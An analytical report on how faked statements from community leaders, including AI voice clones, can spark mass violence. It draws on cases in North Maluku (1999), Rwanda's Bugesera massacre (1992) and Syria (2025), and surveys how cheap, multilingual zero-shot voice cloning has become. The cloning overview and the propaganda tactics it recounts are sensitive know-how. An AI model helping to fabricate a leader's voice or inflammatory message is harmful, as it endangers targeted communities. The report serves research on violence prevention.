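# Faked Messages from Community Leaders and the Risk of Mass Violence

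## How a faked message can lead to killing

Riots and massacres between ethnic or religious groups often follow a rumour. Sometimes the rumour is a faked message from a community leader, as with a forged letter in North Maluku, Indonesia, in 1999 and, it appears, a recording attributed to a Druze cleric in Syria in 2025. Forgers used to need a plausible signature or a good mimic. Software can now copy a voice from a few seconds of speech, often for free, and match it to a moving face. It is uncertain whether this makes large outbreaks of killing more likely, which depends as much on how riots start as on what the software can do.

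### Terms and the two forms

A *community authority* is someone a group listens to, such as a cleric, chief, elder or local political leader. Religious and cultural leaders often have more influence over an audience than politicians do, according to the Dangerous Speech Project, a team that studies how speech leads to violence. A *fabricated statement* is words attributed to someone who did not say or write them, whether forged by hand, performed by an actor or made with AI. A *voice clone* is speech that software generates in a real person's voice, using a sample of their speech. *Synthetic media* is any audio, images or video that AI has generated or altered, including voice clones.

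Two kinds of faked message can lead to killing. In a *false instruction*, a group's own leader seems to call on it to act or warn it of danger. For example, a village might receive a voice message in which its chief seems to say that the people across the river will attack at night. In a *false provocation*, another group's leader seems to insult or threaten the group, such as when a cleric of a neighbouring faith seems to mock the listeners' religion in a clip.

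A false instruction to a chief's own followers is probably harder to fake than a false provocation meant to anger another community. Followers know their chief's voice and manner, so the imitation has to be fairly good, and the chief can correct it in front of people who already trust him. The audience for a false provocation may never have heard the supposed speaker and will be inclined to disbelieve his denial, so a cruder fake can work. Some cases fall between the two. *JeM deploys AI deepfakes of Masood Azhar to revive declining recruitment* (Nanjappa, 2026) reports that Indian intelligence officials believe the Pakistan-based militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed is faking audio and video of its own chief, who has largely stayed out of public view, to win recruits. Those officials speak for one side of a conflict, and the chief may well approve of the faked words.

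*Mass violence* here means an outbreak between groups, or against one, that kills 100 people or more. Anything smaller is *unrest*. The threshold is a convention, but scale matters because rare, very large events may account for most of the total harm. The chance of such events is the *tail risk*. Riot deaths are unevenly distributed. Eight Indian cities with 6% of the country's population accounted for 46% of its deaths in Hindu-Muslim riots between 1950 and 1995, according to data that the political scientist Ashutosh Varshney presented in *Lethal Ethnic Riots* (2003), a report from the United States Institute of Peace.

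### The steps from a fake to a killing

A faked message leads to killing only through a series of steps, each of which can fail. Someone fabricates a statement, attributes it to a known person and circulates it. People believe it, some of them gather or arm themselves, and nobody stops them.

The cost of generating a deepfake (a realistic synthetic imitation of a real person) is approaching zero while detection remains unreliable, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of threats from generative AI. Companies that sell voice cloning can prevent some fakes by refusing to copy a voice until its owner agrees. But in March 2025, Consumer Reports found in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the six companies it assessed failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Consent checks also don't prevent cloning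 with models that developers have published for anyone to run.

The faker then attaches a name to the message. A familiar name makes the words more persuasive, but an anonymous rumour can do damage too. In the Dangerous Speech Project's framework, only inflammatory content and a susceptible audience are always necessary, so a forged name adds to the danger without being essential to it. How much it adds is one of the main uncertainties in this subject. A *counter-message*, a public denial or correction by the person impersonated or someone else the audience trusts, can stop the forged name from having this effect. Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, issued one on 4 December 2026 about an audio clip imitating her voice, according to Newsroom America. A *provenance record*, data attached to a file that show where it came from and how it was edited, can also help, although its absence proves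 little while many genuine recordings have none. But once audiences know that software can fake a voice, a leader who really did threaten his neighbours can dismiss the recording as fake, an advantage known as the *liar's dividend*.

Faked messages rarely spread through the forger alone. The Dangerous Speech Project argues that frightening messages may travel further than purely hateful ones because many people who share them are afraid and have no wish to incite anyone. In India in 2017, people shared a clip that seemed to show a child being kidnapped. Someone had cut it from a Pakistani charity's awareness film and left out the child's safe return. Mobs killed 33 people in India between January 2017 and July 2018 as rumours of this kind spread. WhatsApp responded by letting users forward a message to no more than 20 chats in most countries and five in India. Such a limit slows a message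 but does not stop it, so at best it leaves more time for a denial.

Whether people believe a faked message depends on what they already fear and whom they trust. A warning about another group is more inflammatory where the two have fought before. Corrections also depend on trust. In the late 1960s, American cities ran telephone lines that people could call to check rumours of disorder. According to CityLab (2015), these served mainly white callers in the suburbs, while black residents, who often had little trust in the authorities, relied on neighbours, family and friends. Varshney found a more promising mechanism in Indian cities, where trade unions, professional bodies and political parties with both Hindu and Muslim members were effective at stopping rumours and put pressure on the people most likely to turn violent.

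Most people who believe a frightening message do not hurt anyone. *Countering hate speech chapter 1* (2021) notes that moral, cultural, political and legal inhibitions can keep hateful views from becoming violence. Donald Horowitz of Duke University examined 150 episodes of ethnic violence in some 50 countries, along with about 50 control cases where riots might have occurred but did not. He concluded that a combination of four conditions best explains deadly ethnic riots: hostility between two groups, an event that enrages one of them, a keen sense that killing is justified, and a judgement that the risk to the attackers is low.

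A fake can supply two of these conditions, but the hostility has to be there already. A false provocation is itself the enraging event. A false instruction that warns of an attack supplies the justification. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) explains that a false rumour of a planned attack can make violence look like self-defence. Rumours before past riots have often warned of such attacks. People in Sri Lanka heard that a Tamil army was about to invade the south, and people in northern Nigeria heard much the same about an Ibo army, but neither army existed.

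A faked recording also cannot remove the police. Rioters choose moments when their targets lack protection, and they judge the danger accurately. Horowitz knew of no case in which more rioters died than people they targeted, and inferred that governments can deter riots by raising the risk to those who take part. Varshney was less hopeful, arguing that governments often act for political advantage when they should simply enforce the law. Either way, this last step, the lack of protection, depends very little on technology. Cheap voice cloning increases the number of faked messages and perhaps the share that people believe, but a message that people believe still leads to killing only if the later conditions are met.

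### What cloning software does, and what has changed by 2026

Developers train a voice-cloning model on a very large collection of recorded speech from many speakers. A user then gives the model a short recording of one person and a text, and the model produces audio of that text in roughly that person's voice. Engineers call this "zero-shot" cloning because the model needs no further training on the new speaker.

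Cloning a voice no longer requires a long recording. *Voice Cloning with Very Short Samples* (2024), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, points to research that used between one and twelve seconds of speech. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes cloning from three seconds. A sermon posted online contains far more speech than that.

Language coverage has changed much more. Qwen3-TTS covers ten languages. In April 2026, Zhu, Ye and colleagues presented a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi in *OmniVoice* that covers more than 600. To test it, they ran speech-recognition software over its output in 102 languages and counted wrongly transcribed characters. The average error was 4.00%, against 5.11% for recordings of real people, and it stayed below 5% even for many languages with less than ten hours of training data. This test measures whether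 the words are clear, not whether a chief's relatives would accept the accent, and Zhu and colleagues caution that they do not claim to beat real speech in every language. *X-Voice* (2026) describes a small model, released in May, that makes a cloned voice speak any of 30 languages, and *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports strong results in 16, including Arabic, Indonesian, Malay and Tagalog.

Local languages can give a message emotional force as well as reach. Several Kenyans told Susan Benesch, the founder of the Dangerous Speech Project, that they heard messages in English or Kiswahili with their heads and messages in their mother tongue with their hearts. Until recently, making a convincing fake recording in a minor language required a speaker of that language who could act.

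Cloning a voice now costs close to nothing. The Qwen3-TTS, OmniVoice and X-Voice models are all publicly available, and OmniVoice produces ten seconds of speech in about a third of a second on a single specialised processor. Commercial services mostly cost between $5 and $35 a month, to judge by *Best AI Voice Cloning Tools in 2026*, a vendor's comparison page. Many tools for making fake content need no technical expertise and allow anonymous use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of risks from general-purpose AI, as quoted in ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*.

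The quality of cloned voices is less certain than demonstrations suggest. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-TTS with three other systems on read speech, meetings, emotional speech and air-traffic control. The kind of speech explained four times more of the variation in results than the choice of system did, and Qwen3-TTS trailed on prosody, the rhythm and melody of speaking. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found systematic weaknesses in 18 openly available models under realistic conditions. An impassioned sermon may therefore be harder to fake than a calm announcement. But a short, calm warning is enough for a false instruction, and in one experiment listeners took clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

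AI tools can also generate realistic video of a person from photographs, or alter existing footage so that the person seems to say something new. *AI-Altered Videos of Pakistan's Defence Minister Being Shared as Real* (Anika K, September 2026) documented two such videos. Combined video and audio appears to be easier to recognise as fake than audio alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is one reason to worry more about faked voice messages.

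### Trigger or pretext

According to the Dangerous Speech Project, we generally cannot know that speech caused violence, unless someone forces others to kill under a credible threat of death. People have many reasons for violence, and often do not fully understand their own. On this view, if a mob kills people the day after a faked recording circulates, we generally cannot know that the recording caused the deaths.

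It is hard to tell whether fakes cause killings, because tension usually comes first. Forgers have most reason to make fakes, and audiences most reason to believe them, in places that are already close to violence, so fakes and killings would tend to appear together even if the fakes had no effect. Varshney's work shows how much the response to a provocation depends on the place. In December 1992 Hindu militants destroyed the mosque at Ayodhya, and an estimated 200 to 300 million people across India watched on television. Some cities rioted and others stayed peaceful. In Ahmedabad in 1969, 633 people died after a rumour that a Muslim had killed a cow, yet the same city had escaped the riots of partition in 1947. Varshney attributes the change to the decay of the city's civic organisations, which had been strong in 1947. Horowitz was not fully persuaded by the wider theory, but he also pointed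 to local conditions, suggesting that some of Varshney's peaceful cities were calm because they had several cross-cutting divisions instead of a single Hindu-Muslim one.

There may also be people who want a riot and need only an excuse. If they would soon have found another one, the fake was a *pretext*, and exposing it might only have delayed the killing. If the crowd would otherwise have stayed at home, the fake was a *trigger*, and a quick denial could have prevented the deaths. Scholars disagree about how common each situation is. Varshney found links between politicians and criminals in all eight of India's most riot-prone cities. Horowitz, by contrast, found a "surprisingly limited role of deliberate organization", in the words of his publisher, UC Press. Organised riots more often draw in attackers from outside the neighbourhood, but reports of outsiders are an unreliable sign of organisation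 because residents also blame outsiders to avoid responsibility themselves.

Even less is recorded about fakes that were not followed by violence. Horowitz found that rumours of aggression by the target group almost always circulate before deadly ethnic riots, but to judge how strong this evidence is, we also need to know how often such rumours circulate without a riot. Suppose that tense districts see 1,000 fabricated statements and ten riots in one year, with one fake before each riot. A researcher who studied only the riots would find a fake before every one, even though only 1% of the fakes were followed by a riot. Neither figure would show how many of the ten riots would have happened anyway.

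There is no complete list of faked messages. Fact-checkers catch some. In July 2026, Geo News' *AI-generated audio falsely attributes remarks about Fazlur Rehman's mental health* (2026) exposed fake audio of the son of a Pakistani religious-party leader. But fact-checkers watch national figures, and they probably don't notice when someone impersonates a village elder in a private chat group. Broader counts have a similar gap. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) concludes from public data for 2022 to 2026 that the threat researchers built detectors for did not arrive, and that the recorded harm is mostly sexual imagery and fraud. Its sources include the FBI's internet crime complaints and a British foundation's monitoring of child abuse imagery, neither of which is meant to track local riots. The absence of communal violence from these sources is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

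Researchers have tried to get round these problems in several ways. Case reports can follow one message from phone to street, but they usually begin with an outbreak, so they cannot show how often fakes lead to one. Estimating an average effect requires statistical studies, which compare places with more and less exposure to a broadcast or platform. These are convincing only where exposure varied for reasons unconnected with tension, and they seldom isolate a single message. Experiments can test whether people believe a cloned voice or trust a leader's correction, but no ethical experiment goes as far as violence. Models of crowds show what would follow from given assumptions about how people join in, so their results are reliable only if those assumptions are. Records of prevention work document what mediators and rumour-checkers did and whether calm followed, but they usually lack a comparable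 place where nobody intervened.

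## Forged letters and false broadcasts before voice cloning

Faked messages accompanied mass killing long before software could copy a voice. Two cases that researchers have studied especially closely are a letter that circulated in eastern Indonesia in 1999 and a news item that Rwandan state radio broadcast in 1992. Both countries were already in serious conflict when the fakes appeared, so it is hard to tell how much the fakes added to the violence.

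### A letter in North Maluku, 1999

The conflict in North Maluku began over land. In 1975 the Indonesian government feared that the volcano on the small island of Makian was about to erupt, and moved the islanders to Kao, a district on the much larger island of Halmahera. Officials treated the land there as empty, but most of it belonged to the Pagu, one of four indigenous groups that make up the people of Kao, as Duncan explains in *The Devil is in the Details* (2007). Relations between the two groups stayed cool for the next 25 years. The people of Kao resented the loss of their land and thought the government favoured the newcomers, while the Makian thought their neighbours lazy and jealous of their success. The Makian were all Muslim. About 80% of the Kao were Christian and the rest Muslim, but being Kao mattered more to them than religion did, according to the International Crisis Group's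 *Indonesia* (2000).

In May 1999 the government gave the Makian a district of their own, Malifut, and included several indigenous villages in it over the protests of the Kao. The new district would receive the tax revenue from a gold mine, the only industry in the area. Kao leaders had warned of bloodshed as early as February. On 18 August, the day officials planned to inaugurate the district, people from Malifut fought with people from Sosol, one of the villages due for transfer. Duncan records that the Makian burned down two Pagu villages. Usman, in *The Bloodshed in North Halmahera*, names four people who died at Sosol. The International Crisis Group counts more than a dozen deaths before the Sultan of Ternate, a Muslim ruler whom many Kao credited with magical powers, persuaded the fighters to put down their weapons.

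The truce lasted two months. On 24 October Kao fighters attacked again, destroyed Malifut and killed about 100 of its inhabitants. Soldiers did not protect the town but helped the survivors leave. The survivors fled to Ternate and Tidore, two small, mainly Muslim islands off Halmahera's west coast. The International Crisis Group puts their number at 4,000, and Duncan puts it at about 15,000. The conflict had reached the threshold of mass violence before anyone rioted over a letter.

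A pamphlet then spread through Ternate and Tidore in the name of the Reverend Sammy Titaley, who chaired the synod of the Protestant Church of Maluku. According to Smith Alhadar's *The forgotten war in North Maluku* (2007), the supposed author called on Christians to wage a holy war against Muslims and convert them, and wrote of Muslims with contempt. The pamphlet appears to be the one that *Hoax*, an essay in the Indonesian newspaper Kompas, identifies by the title "Counterattack Plan of the Bloody Sosol". Sosol was the village where the fighting over the new district had started. Whoever wrote the pamphlet presented a quarrel over land and revenue as the first battle of a religious war.

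In early November, Muslims rioted on Tidore and, three days later, on Ternate. Alhadar, who was born on Ternate, reports that dozens of people died there. He estimates that between 10,000 and 20,000 Christians and ethnic Chinese escaped to Manado. Duncan gives a figure of around 13,000, including some who went to Halmahera. The Sultan of Ternate sent 4,000 of his customary guards into the streets to protect Christians, and his opponents called him an enemy of Islam for it. By the end of December, fighters loyal to the rival Sultan of Tidore had defeated the guards.

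Most of the deaths came later and elsewhere. In November, mainly Makian forces destroyed almost every Christian community in the central Halmahera district of Oba. Christians who fled took accounts of what they had suffered north to the town of Tobelo, where tension was already high. Usman describes anonymous pamphlets that circulated there before Christmas. Some warned Christians to stay at home because of coming bloodshed, and others warned Muslims of an imminent Christian attack. On 26 December somebody threw stones at a church. By 1 January Christians had killed at least 500 Muslims in the district and driven out more than 10,000, according to the International Crisis Group. A week later, over 100,000 people rallied in Jakarta to demand a holy war in defence of Maluku's Muslims. In May about 3,000 members of a new militia, Laskar Jihad, left Java for the region. On 19 June 2000 jihad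 fighters from Ternate killed at least 200 Christians in the village of Duma. The main hostilities ended that month.

Estimates of the death toll range from at least 2,000, in Kompas, to almost 4,000, in the publisher's description of Wilson's *Ethno-Religious Violence in Indonesia*. Usman, citing earlier work by Wilson, puts it at around 3,000. Duncan counts over 220,000 displaced people, almost a quarter of the population, and the description of Wilson's book gives about 300,000.

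### Was the letter forged, and did it matter?

The case for forgery rests mainly on motive. Alhadar argues that no church leader would have wanted a second war while Christians were still fighting Muslims in Ambon, to the south. North Maluku was mostly Muslim, so a call to arms would only have made its Christians an easy target. The argument is persuasive but indirect. Alhadar also describes the pamphlet first as signed by Titaley and then as unsigned, so it is unclear what kind of imitation readers saw.

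Others reached the same conclusion. On 20 November 1999, within weeks of the riots, the Indonesian magazine Gatra ran an article whose headline blamed a false letter. The anthropologist Nils Bubandt later wrote two studies of such documents. The journal Cultural Anthropology reproduces the "Bloody Sosol" letter on its companion page to the second study, *From the Enemy's Point of View*, and labels it a false religious pamphlet.

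Alhadar thought the riots could not have been spontaneous and that the forger must have been a professional agitator who knew local society well. President Abdurrahman Wahid said that someone in Jakarta had controlled the Ternate riot. Alhadar suggested that allies of Suharto, the president who had fallen the year before, might have worked with generals who faced trial for human rights abuses. Local politicians also had motives. Tidore and Ternate were competing to be the capital of the new province, and politicians from Tidore and Makian wanted to keep the Ternate elite out of power. None of this proves anyone's guilt. The International Crisis Group asked members of the government to stop making unsubstantiated allegations about provocateurs, because these fed the fears of both communities.

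Bubandt's *Rumors, Pamphlets, and the Politics of Paranoia in Indonesia* (2008) argues that writing can strengthen a rumour by giving it authority, and that photocopying lets people pass it on unchanged. This challenges the usual view that rumours draw their force from being spontaneous and anonymous. His later study is about the forger. To write a convincing false letter from an enemy, a person has to imagine that enemy's thoughts and feelings, or at least imagine them as the intended readers do. For a false provocation, the second may be enough. Muslims on Tidore had probably never seen a private letter from the head of the Protestant church, so the text had to match their fears rather than his writing style.

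Writers on the conflict disagree about how much the letter mattered. Alhadar states that it triggered the conflict in Ternate and Tidore. Duncan writes, a little more cautiously, that the violence spread to the two islands when the letter appeared, and that the letter infuriated part of the Muslim community. The International Crisis Group does not name Titaley. It calls the flight of the Makian the crucial factor and refers only in general terms to propaganda about Christian plots. By its account, thousands of people who had just lost their homes arrived in Ternate and began agitating for reprisals, which might well have been enough to cause violence without a forged letter.

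*Provocation or Excuse?* (2011), which reconstructs the sequence of events in an Indonesian religious conflict, is more sceptical still. It concludes that elite propaganda often does not provoke rioters, who act in their own interest. Their violence then sets off a chain of events that ends in large-scale conflict. Escalation is most likely where local security forces cannot act, many people sympathise with innocent victims, and people feel intensely insecure. North Maluku met all three conditions by the end of 1999. If this is right, the largest death tolls had more to do with real massacres, and stories about them, than with an invented threat. Duncan's fieldwork partly supports this. He found that detailed accounts of killings, told by people who had escaped, inspired others to carry out further attacks and gave them a justification.

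The choice of victims suggests that the letter still had some effect. The Makian had a quarrel with the Kao, including Muslim Kao who had fought against them. That quarrel gave them no reason to attack the Christians of Ternate and Tidore, yet the rioters attacked Christians regardless of their ethnic group. The letter supplied a reason to treat all Christians as one hostile group. News from Ambon, where Christians and Muslims had been killing each other since January, would have encouraged the same view. The letter most likely helped to widen the choice of victims and perhaps made the riots start sooner, in a place where some violence was already probable.

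### A broadcast in Bugesera, 1992

In Rwanda, by contrast, the state itself spread the false message. On 1 October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel movement dominated by Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda. Many Hutu feared a massacre like those that Tutsi had carried out in neighbouring Burundi. According to Human Rights Watch's *Propaganda and Practice*, President Juvénal Habyarimana's government knew that the rebels were weak after their first losses but exaggerated the danger to win support. Officials faked an attack on the capital on the night of 4 October and blamed the RPF.

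Investigators later found an anonymous propagandist's note in the southern prefecture of Butare. Its author recommended inventing events to support propaganda and using "accusation in a mirror", which meant accusing opponents of exactly what one's own side was planning. Listeners would believe that they were under attack and had a right to defend themselves. Human Rights Watch found no proof that officials had read the note, though officials regularly used both techniques.

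Bugesera, near the border with Burundi, was a likely place for trouble. Many Hutu from the north-west, the president's home region, had recently settled there beside Tutsi who had lived in the area for about three decades. Some young Tutsi had crossed the border to join the rebels, and local authorities publicised their departure to turn Hutu residents against the Tutsi who remained. In late February and early March 1992 Hassan Ngeze, who edited the extremist newspaper Kangura, visited several times to spread tracts and rumours about rebel infiltrators. On 1 March the Liberal Party, an opposition party with many Tutsi members, held a local meeting. A tract then circulated accusing its leader of being a rebel and an assassin.

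On 3 March Radio Rwanda warned five times that Tutsi were about to kill Hutu in Bugesera, especially political leaders. The station attributed the warning to a press release from a human rights group in Nairobi. The warning was false, but the next night some Hutu who believed it began to kill their Tutsi neighbours.

People who heard the broadcast had little means of checking it. Radio Rwanda was the government's station, and people learned from it about official appointments and school examination results. About 29% of households owned a radio in 1991, but people without one listened in the local bar or heard the news from neighbours. The RPF had its own station, but its signal did not cover the whole country and many people were afraid to listen. Any denial from that side would also have come from the people the broadcast accused.

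The forgers probably chose a foreign rights group as the supposed source deliberately. An outside organisation has no obvious stake in a local quarrel, so its warning seems more neutral than one from a party newspaper or a Hutu politician. Habyarimana's government clearly understood the value of such a source. A year later, when an international commission blamed the president and his circle for the massacres, he had four fake human rights organisations set up to discredit its members.

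Bugesera was the first place where authorities used the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia, to kill Tutsi. The militia took over much of the public role that officials had played in earlier massacres. Soldiers in civilian clothes joined the killers, while others in uniform disarmed Tutsi and kept them trapped until the killing teams arrived. This coordination suggests that the attack did not depend on listeners' spontaneous anger. The broadcast gave ordinary Hutu a reason to take part, and it fit the excuse officials often gave after such killings, that the victims had been planning an attack themselves.

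Human Rights Watch estimates that all the attacks between 1990 and 1993 killed some 2,000 Tutsi and dozens of Hutu. Estimates for Bugesera alone vary, but most are of a few hundred deaths, enough to qualify as mass violence.

Those responsible faced mild consequences. After opposition parties joined the government in April 1992, Ferdinand Nahimana lost the post from which he had supervised Radio Rwanda. He went on to lead RTLM, the private station that became notorious for its broadcasts during the 1994 genocide. The radio journalist Jean-Baptiste Bamwanga lost his job for his part in inciting the Bugesera killings, but became director of Radio Rwanda once the genocide had begun. Rwandan activists took diplomats to see what had happened in Bugesera, and the diplomats protested jointly to the government, but no court convicted anyone for the massacres of those years.

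### What the other Rwandan massacres suggest

Bugesera was one of five major attacks on Tutsi between 1990 and 1993, so the killings there, which followed a false broadcast, can be compared with similar killings that did not. Each attack came after a military or political challenge to Habyarimana. Before Bugesera, the challenge was the opposition's demand for a share of government, which tens of thousands of people had demonstrated for in January 1992. Human Rights Watch concludes that the president's supporters used the massacres to make it appear that Hutu everywhere opposed concessions.

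The false stories varied from place to place. At Kibilira in October 1990, officials told people that Tutsi had killed two well-known colonels from the region. Others spread a rumour about attacks on schoolchildren. In early 1991 soldiers staged a fake assault on a military camp in the north-west to stir up hatred of the Bagogwe, a Tutsi subgroup. In the winter of 1992 to 1993 the stories were about killers hiding in a forest and a stranger with a red bag. The press release credited to a source in Nairobi was useful to officials, but without it they would probably have found another way to justify an attack in Bugesera.

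Frightened people also did not always do what the propagandists wanted. After the fake assault on the camp, the Hutu of one commune wanted to run away, and their mayor had trouble persuading them to stay and attack their neighbours. In communities that showed no enthusiasm even for looting, the violence went no further. A false warning of attack can therefore lead people to flee, guard their homes or do nothing, and in Rwanda it took local officials to turn fear into killing. Local officials could also stop the killing. At Kibilira, two policemen restored order without firing a shot by blowing their whistles and announcing that the killing was over. In January 1993 two mayors halted attacks during the international commission's visit, and the killing resumed within hours of its departure.

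A later episode shows that the propagandists depended little on forgery. On 22 November 1992 Léon Mugesera, a politician in the ruling party, gave a speech that amounted to an open call for the killing of Tutsi and of opposition members. National radio broadcast excerpts from a recording, and people passed cassette copies around Kigali and other towns. A former colleague condemned the speech in an open letter, and the justice minister issued a warrant for Mugesera's arrest, but he escaped to Canada. A government whose own politicians call for violence in public has less need to fabricate such calls. Fabricated statements may be most useful to people who want violence but have no leader willing to call for it publicly.

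### False instructions and false provocations

The North Maluku letter was a false provocation because it angered Muslims with words that a Christian leader had apparently written. It was addressed to Christians, and the forger presumably wanted Muslims to think they had seen something that Christians had meant to keep to themselves. If Titaley's own followers had read and believed it, the same text would have been a false instruction.

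The Bugesera communiqué is closer to a false instruction, because it warned Hutu listeners of danger. But it was attributed to a foreign organisation rather than a Hutu leader, and its authority came partly from the state radio that broadcast it. The anonymous pamphlets in Tobelo also carried warnings, addressed to both communities. These examples suggest that a false warning can work without a community authority's name if the channel is familiar or people are already afraid.

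A letter restricting Muslim prayers at the end of Ramadan preceded violence in Tolikara, in Indonesian Papua, in July 2015. It bore the name of the local branch of an evangelical church. A crowd disrupted the prayers, security forces opened fire, and shops and a Muslim prayer house burned down. People have disputed whether church leaders authorised the letter, so calling it a forgery takes a side in that dispute. If they did not authorise it, it was both a false instruction to local Christians and a false provocation to Muslims elsewhere in Indonesia who read about it.

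In Bangladesh, crowds have attacked religious minorities over Facebook posts linked to ordinary people rather than community leaders. At Ramu in September 2012, crowds burned Buddhist temples and homes after another user tagged a local Buddhist man in an image insulting the Quran, which then appeared on his account. At Nasirnagar in 2016, crowds attacked Hindu homes and temples over a post on a Hindu fisherman's account. In both cases the crowds seem to have treated the account holder as a representative of his religion. Similar attacks followed in other years. These attacks caused great damage but fell far short of mass violence.

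The false provocations in Ternate and Bangladesh did not need a good imitation, so voice cloning may not add much to fakes of that kind. It should help more with faking instructions from a group's own chief or cleric. But the killing in North Maluku and Bugesera, the two best-documented cases, did not depend on faked instructions like these, so those cases give little evidence of how well such instructions would work.

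### What case reports can prove

Case reports are useful for establishing the order of events. In North Maluku, they show that people were killing each other over the new district more than two months before the riots on Ternate and Tidore, so the letter cannot explain how the conflict began. In Rwanda, they show that the killing in Bugesera started the night after the broadcast, that Ngeze had been spreading similar rumours for days beforehand, and that soldiers and militiamen took part. They can also show who had access to a printing press or radio station, and who failed to intervene.

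The order of events is much weaker evidence of cause. The riots on Tidore in November 1999 followed both the letter and the arrival of thousands of refugees, so their timing does not show how much each contributed. The Rwandan comparison is stronger evidence because similar massacres took place with different false stories, but it does not show how many more people joined in at Bugesera because they had heard the news on the radio.

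Memory and interest also affect the record. The Kompas essay, based partly on interviews in 2019, places the "Bloody Sosol" leaflets in Ternate around January 1999, seven months before the fight at Sosol. Usman dates the destruction of Malifut to November and puts the dead in the thousands, while the International Crisis Group gives late October and about 100 dead. Such errors matter when the argument depends on whether a leaflet appeared before or after a riot.

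Survivors and former fighters may also have reasons to prefer one explanation. After the wars in Maluku, Christians and Muslims who had to live together again found it easier to agree that outsiders had tricked them than to discuss what they had done to each other. A forged letter fits that account well. Rwandan officials had the opposite incentive, and told foreigners that the killings were an outburst of popular rage that they could not control. An investigator who accepted either story without checking it would overstate the role of the fake in Maluku or understate it in Rwanda.

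Courts may also introduce bias. *Remembering the causes of collective violence and the role of propaganda*, a study of the Yugoslav wars, argues that judgments in international criminal law have given too much weight to the direct influence of hate propaganda. It finds, like other research among people who lived through such wars, that propaganda played a secondary but significant role. The two cases here fit that finding. In each, armed people with a purpose were already present, and others learned whom to fear partly from the fake.

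Case reports also miss most of the fakes that failed. A leader may have denied the message in time, or neighbours may have checked the story together, as the residents of one mixed village on Ambon did throughout the fighting there. The Rwandan communities that refused to loot are rare recorded examples of such failures, known only because investigators were already there to study the places where the killing went ahead.

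## The recording attributed to a Druze cleric in Syria, 2025

In late April 2025 an audio clip of a man insulting the Prophet Muhammad spread on Syrian social media, attributed to Marwan Kiwan, a sheikh from the Druze religious minority. Kiwan said the voice was not his. Within a week roughly a hundred people had died in fighting between Druze and Sunni gunmen, and in July a much larger wave of violence in the Druze heartland killed more than 1,700. The order of events is clearer here than in North Maluku because reporters were working while the clip was still spreading, and investigators later interviewed 409 people for *International Human Rights Law and International Humanitarian Law violations*, which the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria published in March 2026.

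The Druze follow a faith that grew out of Shia Islam about a thousand years ago. According to The Irish Times' *Syria’s largely secular Druze community drawn into sectarian conflict*, some 700,000 of them live in Syria, mainly in the southern province of Suwayda and in suburbs of Damascus. They mostly kept out of the civil war. After Sunni Islamist rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, Druze leaders argued with the new government, and with each other, over who should police their areas and whether their militias should disarm. In March 2025, massacres on the coast killed about 1,500 people, most of them from Assad's Alawite minority. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights (SOHR), a monitoring group based in Britain, blamed most of those deaths on government or pro-government forces, the Kurdish outlet Rudaw reported.

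### The clip, the denial and the first attack

The clip went viral late on Saturday 26 April, according to The Media Line's *Syria Probes Viral Blasphemous Audio as Sectarian Unrest Turns Deadly* (2025), or overnight from Sunday to Monday, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Fake Audio Sparks Deadly Sectarian Clashes Near Damascus* (2025). Protests followed in several cities. In Homs, angry students reportedly stormed Druze students' rooms to force them out of university housing, injuring several.

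Kiwan responded in a video, "categorically" denying that he had made the recording and calling its maker an evil man who wanted to set Syrians against each other, according to *At least 10 killed in Syria after clashes sparked by audio clip* (Sanadiki, 2025). He also asked viewers to compare his voice with the clip. The Interior Ministry announced an investigation and said its first findings did not point to him.

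The press reports don't give the hour of either statement, so it is hard to judge how much time a correction had to spread. Asharq Al-Awsat describes both statements before it describes the attack on the suburb of Jaramana, and the UN Commission writes that tension grew despite the ministry's finding. But The New Arab's *Deadly clashes in Syria's Jaramana after audio recording insulting Prophet Muhammad circulates* (2025) dates a ministry statement to Tuesday 29 April, the day of the attack.

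Armed men attacked Jaramana, a mainly Druze and Christian town on the south-eastern edge of Damascus, in the early hours of that Tuesday. They reached one of the town's checkpoints at about 2 a.m. and began arguing with the Druze guards about the clip, according to eyewitnesses in New Lines' *Syria's Druze Are Wary in the Wake of Attacks*, which places the scene a day earlier than other reports do. The UN Commission heard that a Druze member of the Internal Security Forces, the government's police, saw non-Druze colleagues wave through several armed men on motorbikes. The men identified him as Druze and opened fire, wounding him and killing two other Druze officers and a civilian.

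Fighting with mortars and machine guns lasted until morning. Rudaw first described the attackers as gunmen from Mleiha, a mainly Sunni town nearby, and a day later as gunmen affiliated with the government (Rudaw, 2025). The governor of Damascus denied that government security forces had started the fighting, according to a local activist in North Press' *Damascus governor denies security forces’ role in Jaramana attack*.

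More statements came out on Tuesday. Khoja reported in *Druze religious authority condemns armed attack in southern Damascus* that Jaramana's Druze religious authority condemned the attack and any insult to the Prophet, and called the clip a deliberate attempt to sow division. Youssef Jarbou, one of the three most senior Druze sheikhs in Syria, appealed for national unity. Another of the three, Hikmat al-Hijri, called the attack terrorism and accused the authorities of failing to provide security. Muslim clerics joined Druze clerics in condemning the clip. The authorities imposed a curfew on Jaramana and two other towns, Sahnaya and Ashrafiyat Sahnaya.

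Negotiators also agreed that day on a new joint security force for Jaramana, the town where the killing started. The force was still in place almost a year later, so the truce held there.

### Sahnaya and the road to Suwayda

Despite the curfew, the fighting spread to Ashrafiyat Sahnaya, about 13 kilometres south-west of Jaramana. Fighters from the Men of Dignity, the largest Druze armed group, shared a checkpoint there with Sunni fighters displaced by the civil war. Early on 29 April the two sides began shooting at each other. They agreed a truce that evening, but it collapsed when tribal fighters and other armed groups arrived to support the Sunnis.

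On 30 April government forces entered the town along with irregular fighters. A munition dropped from a small drone killed at least five men. The UN Commission describes armed men marching through the streets with sectarian chants, then raiding and looting houses and killing Druze civilians. They shot an elderly sheikh in the street after he confronted men who were entering his brother's home. They took away a former mayor and his son, whose bodies were found the next day. The former mayor was apparently the man who had appeared in a video welcoming the government forces.

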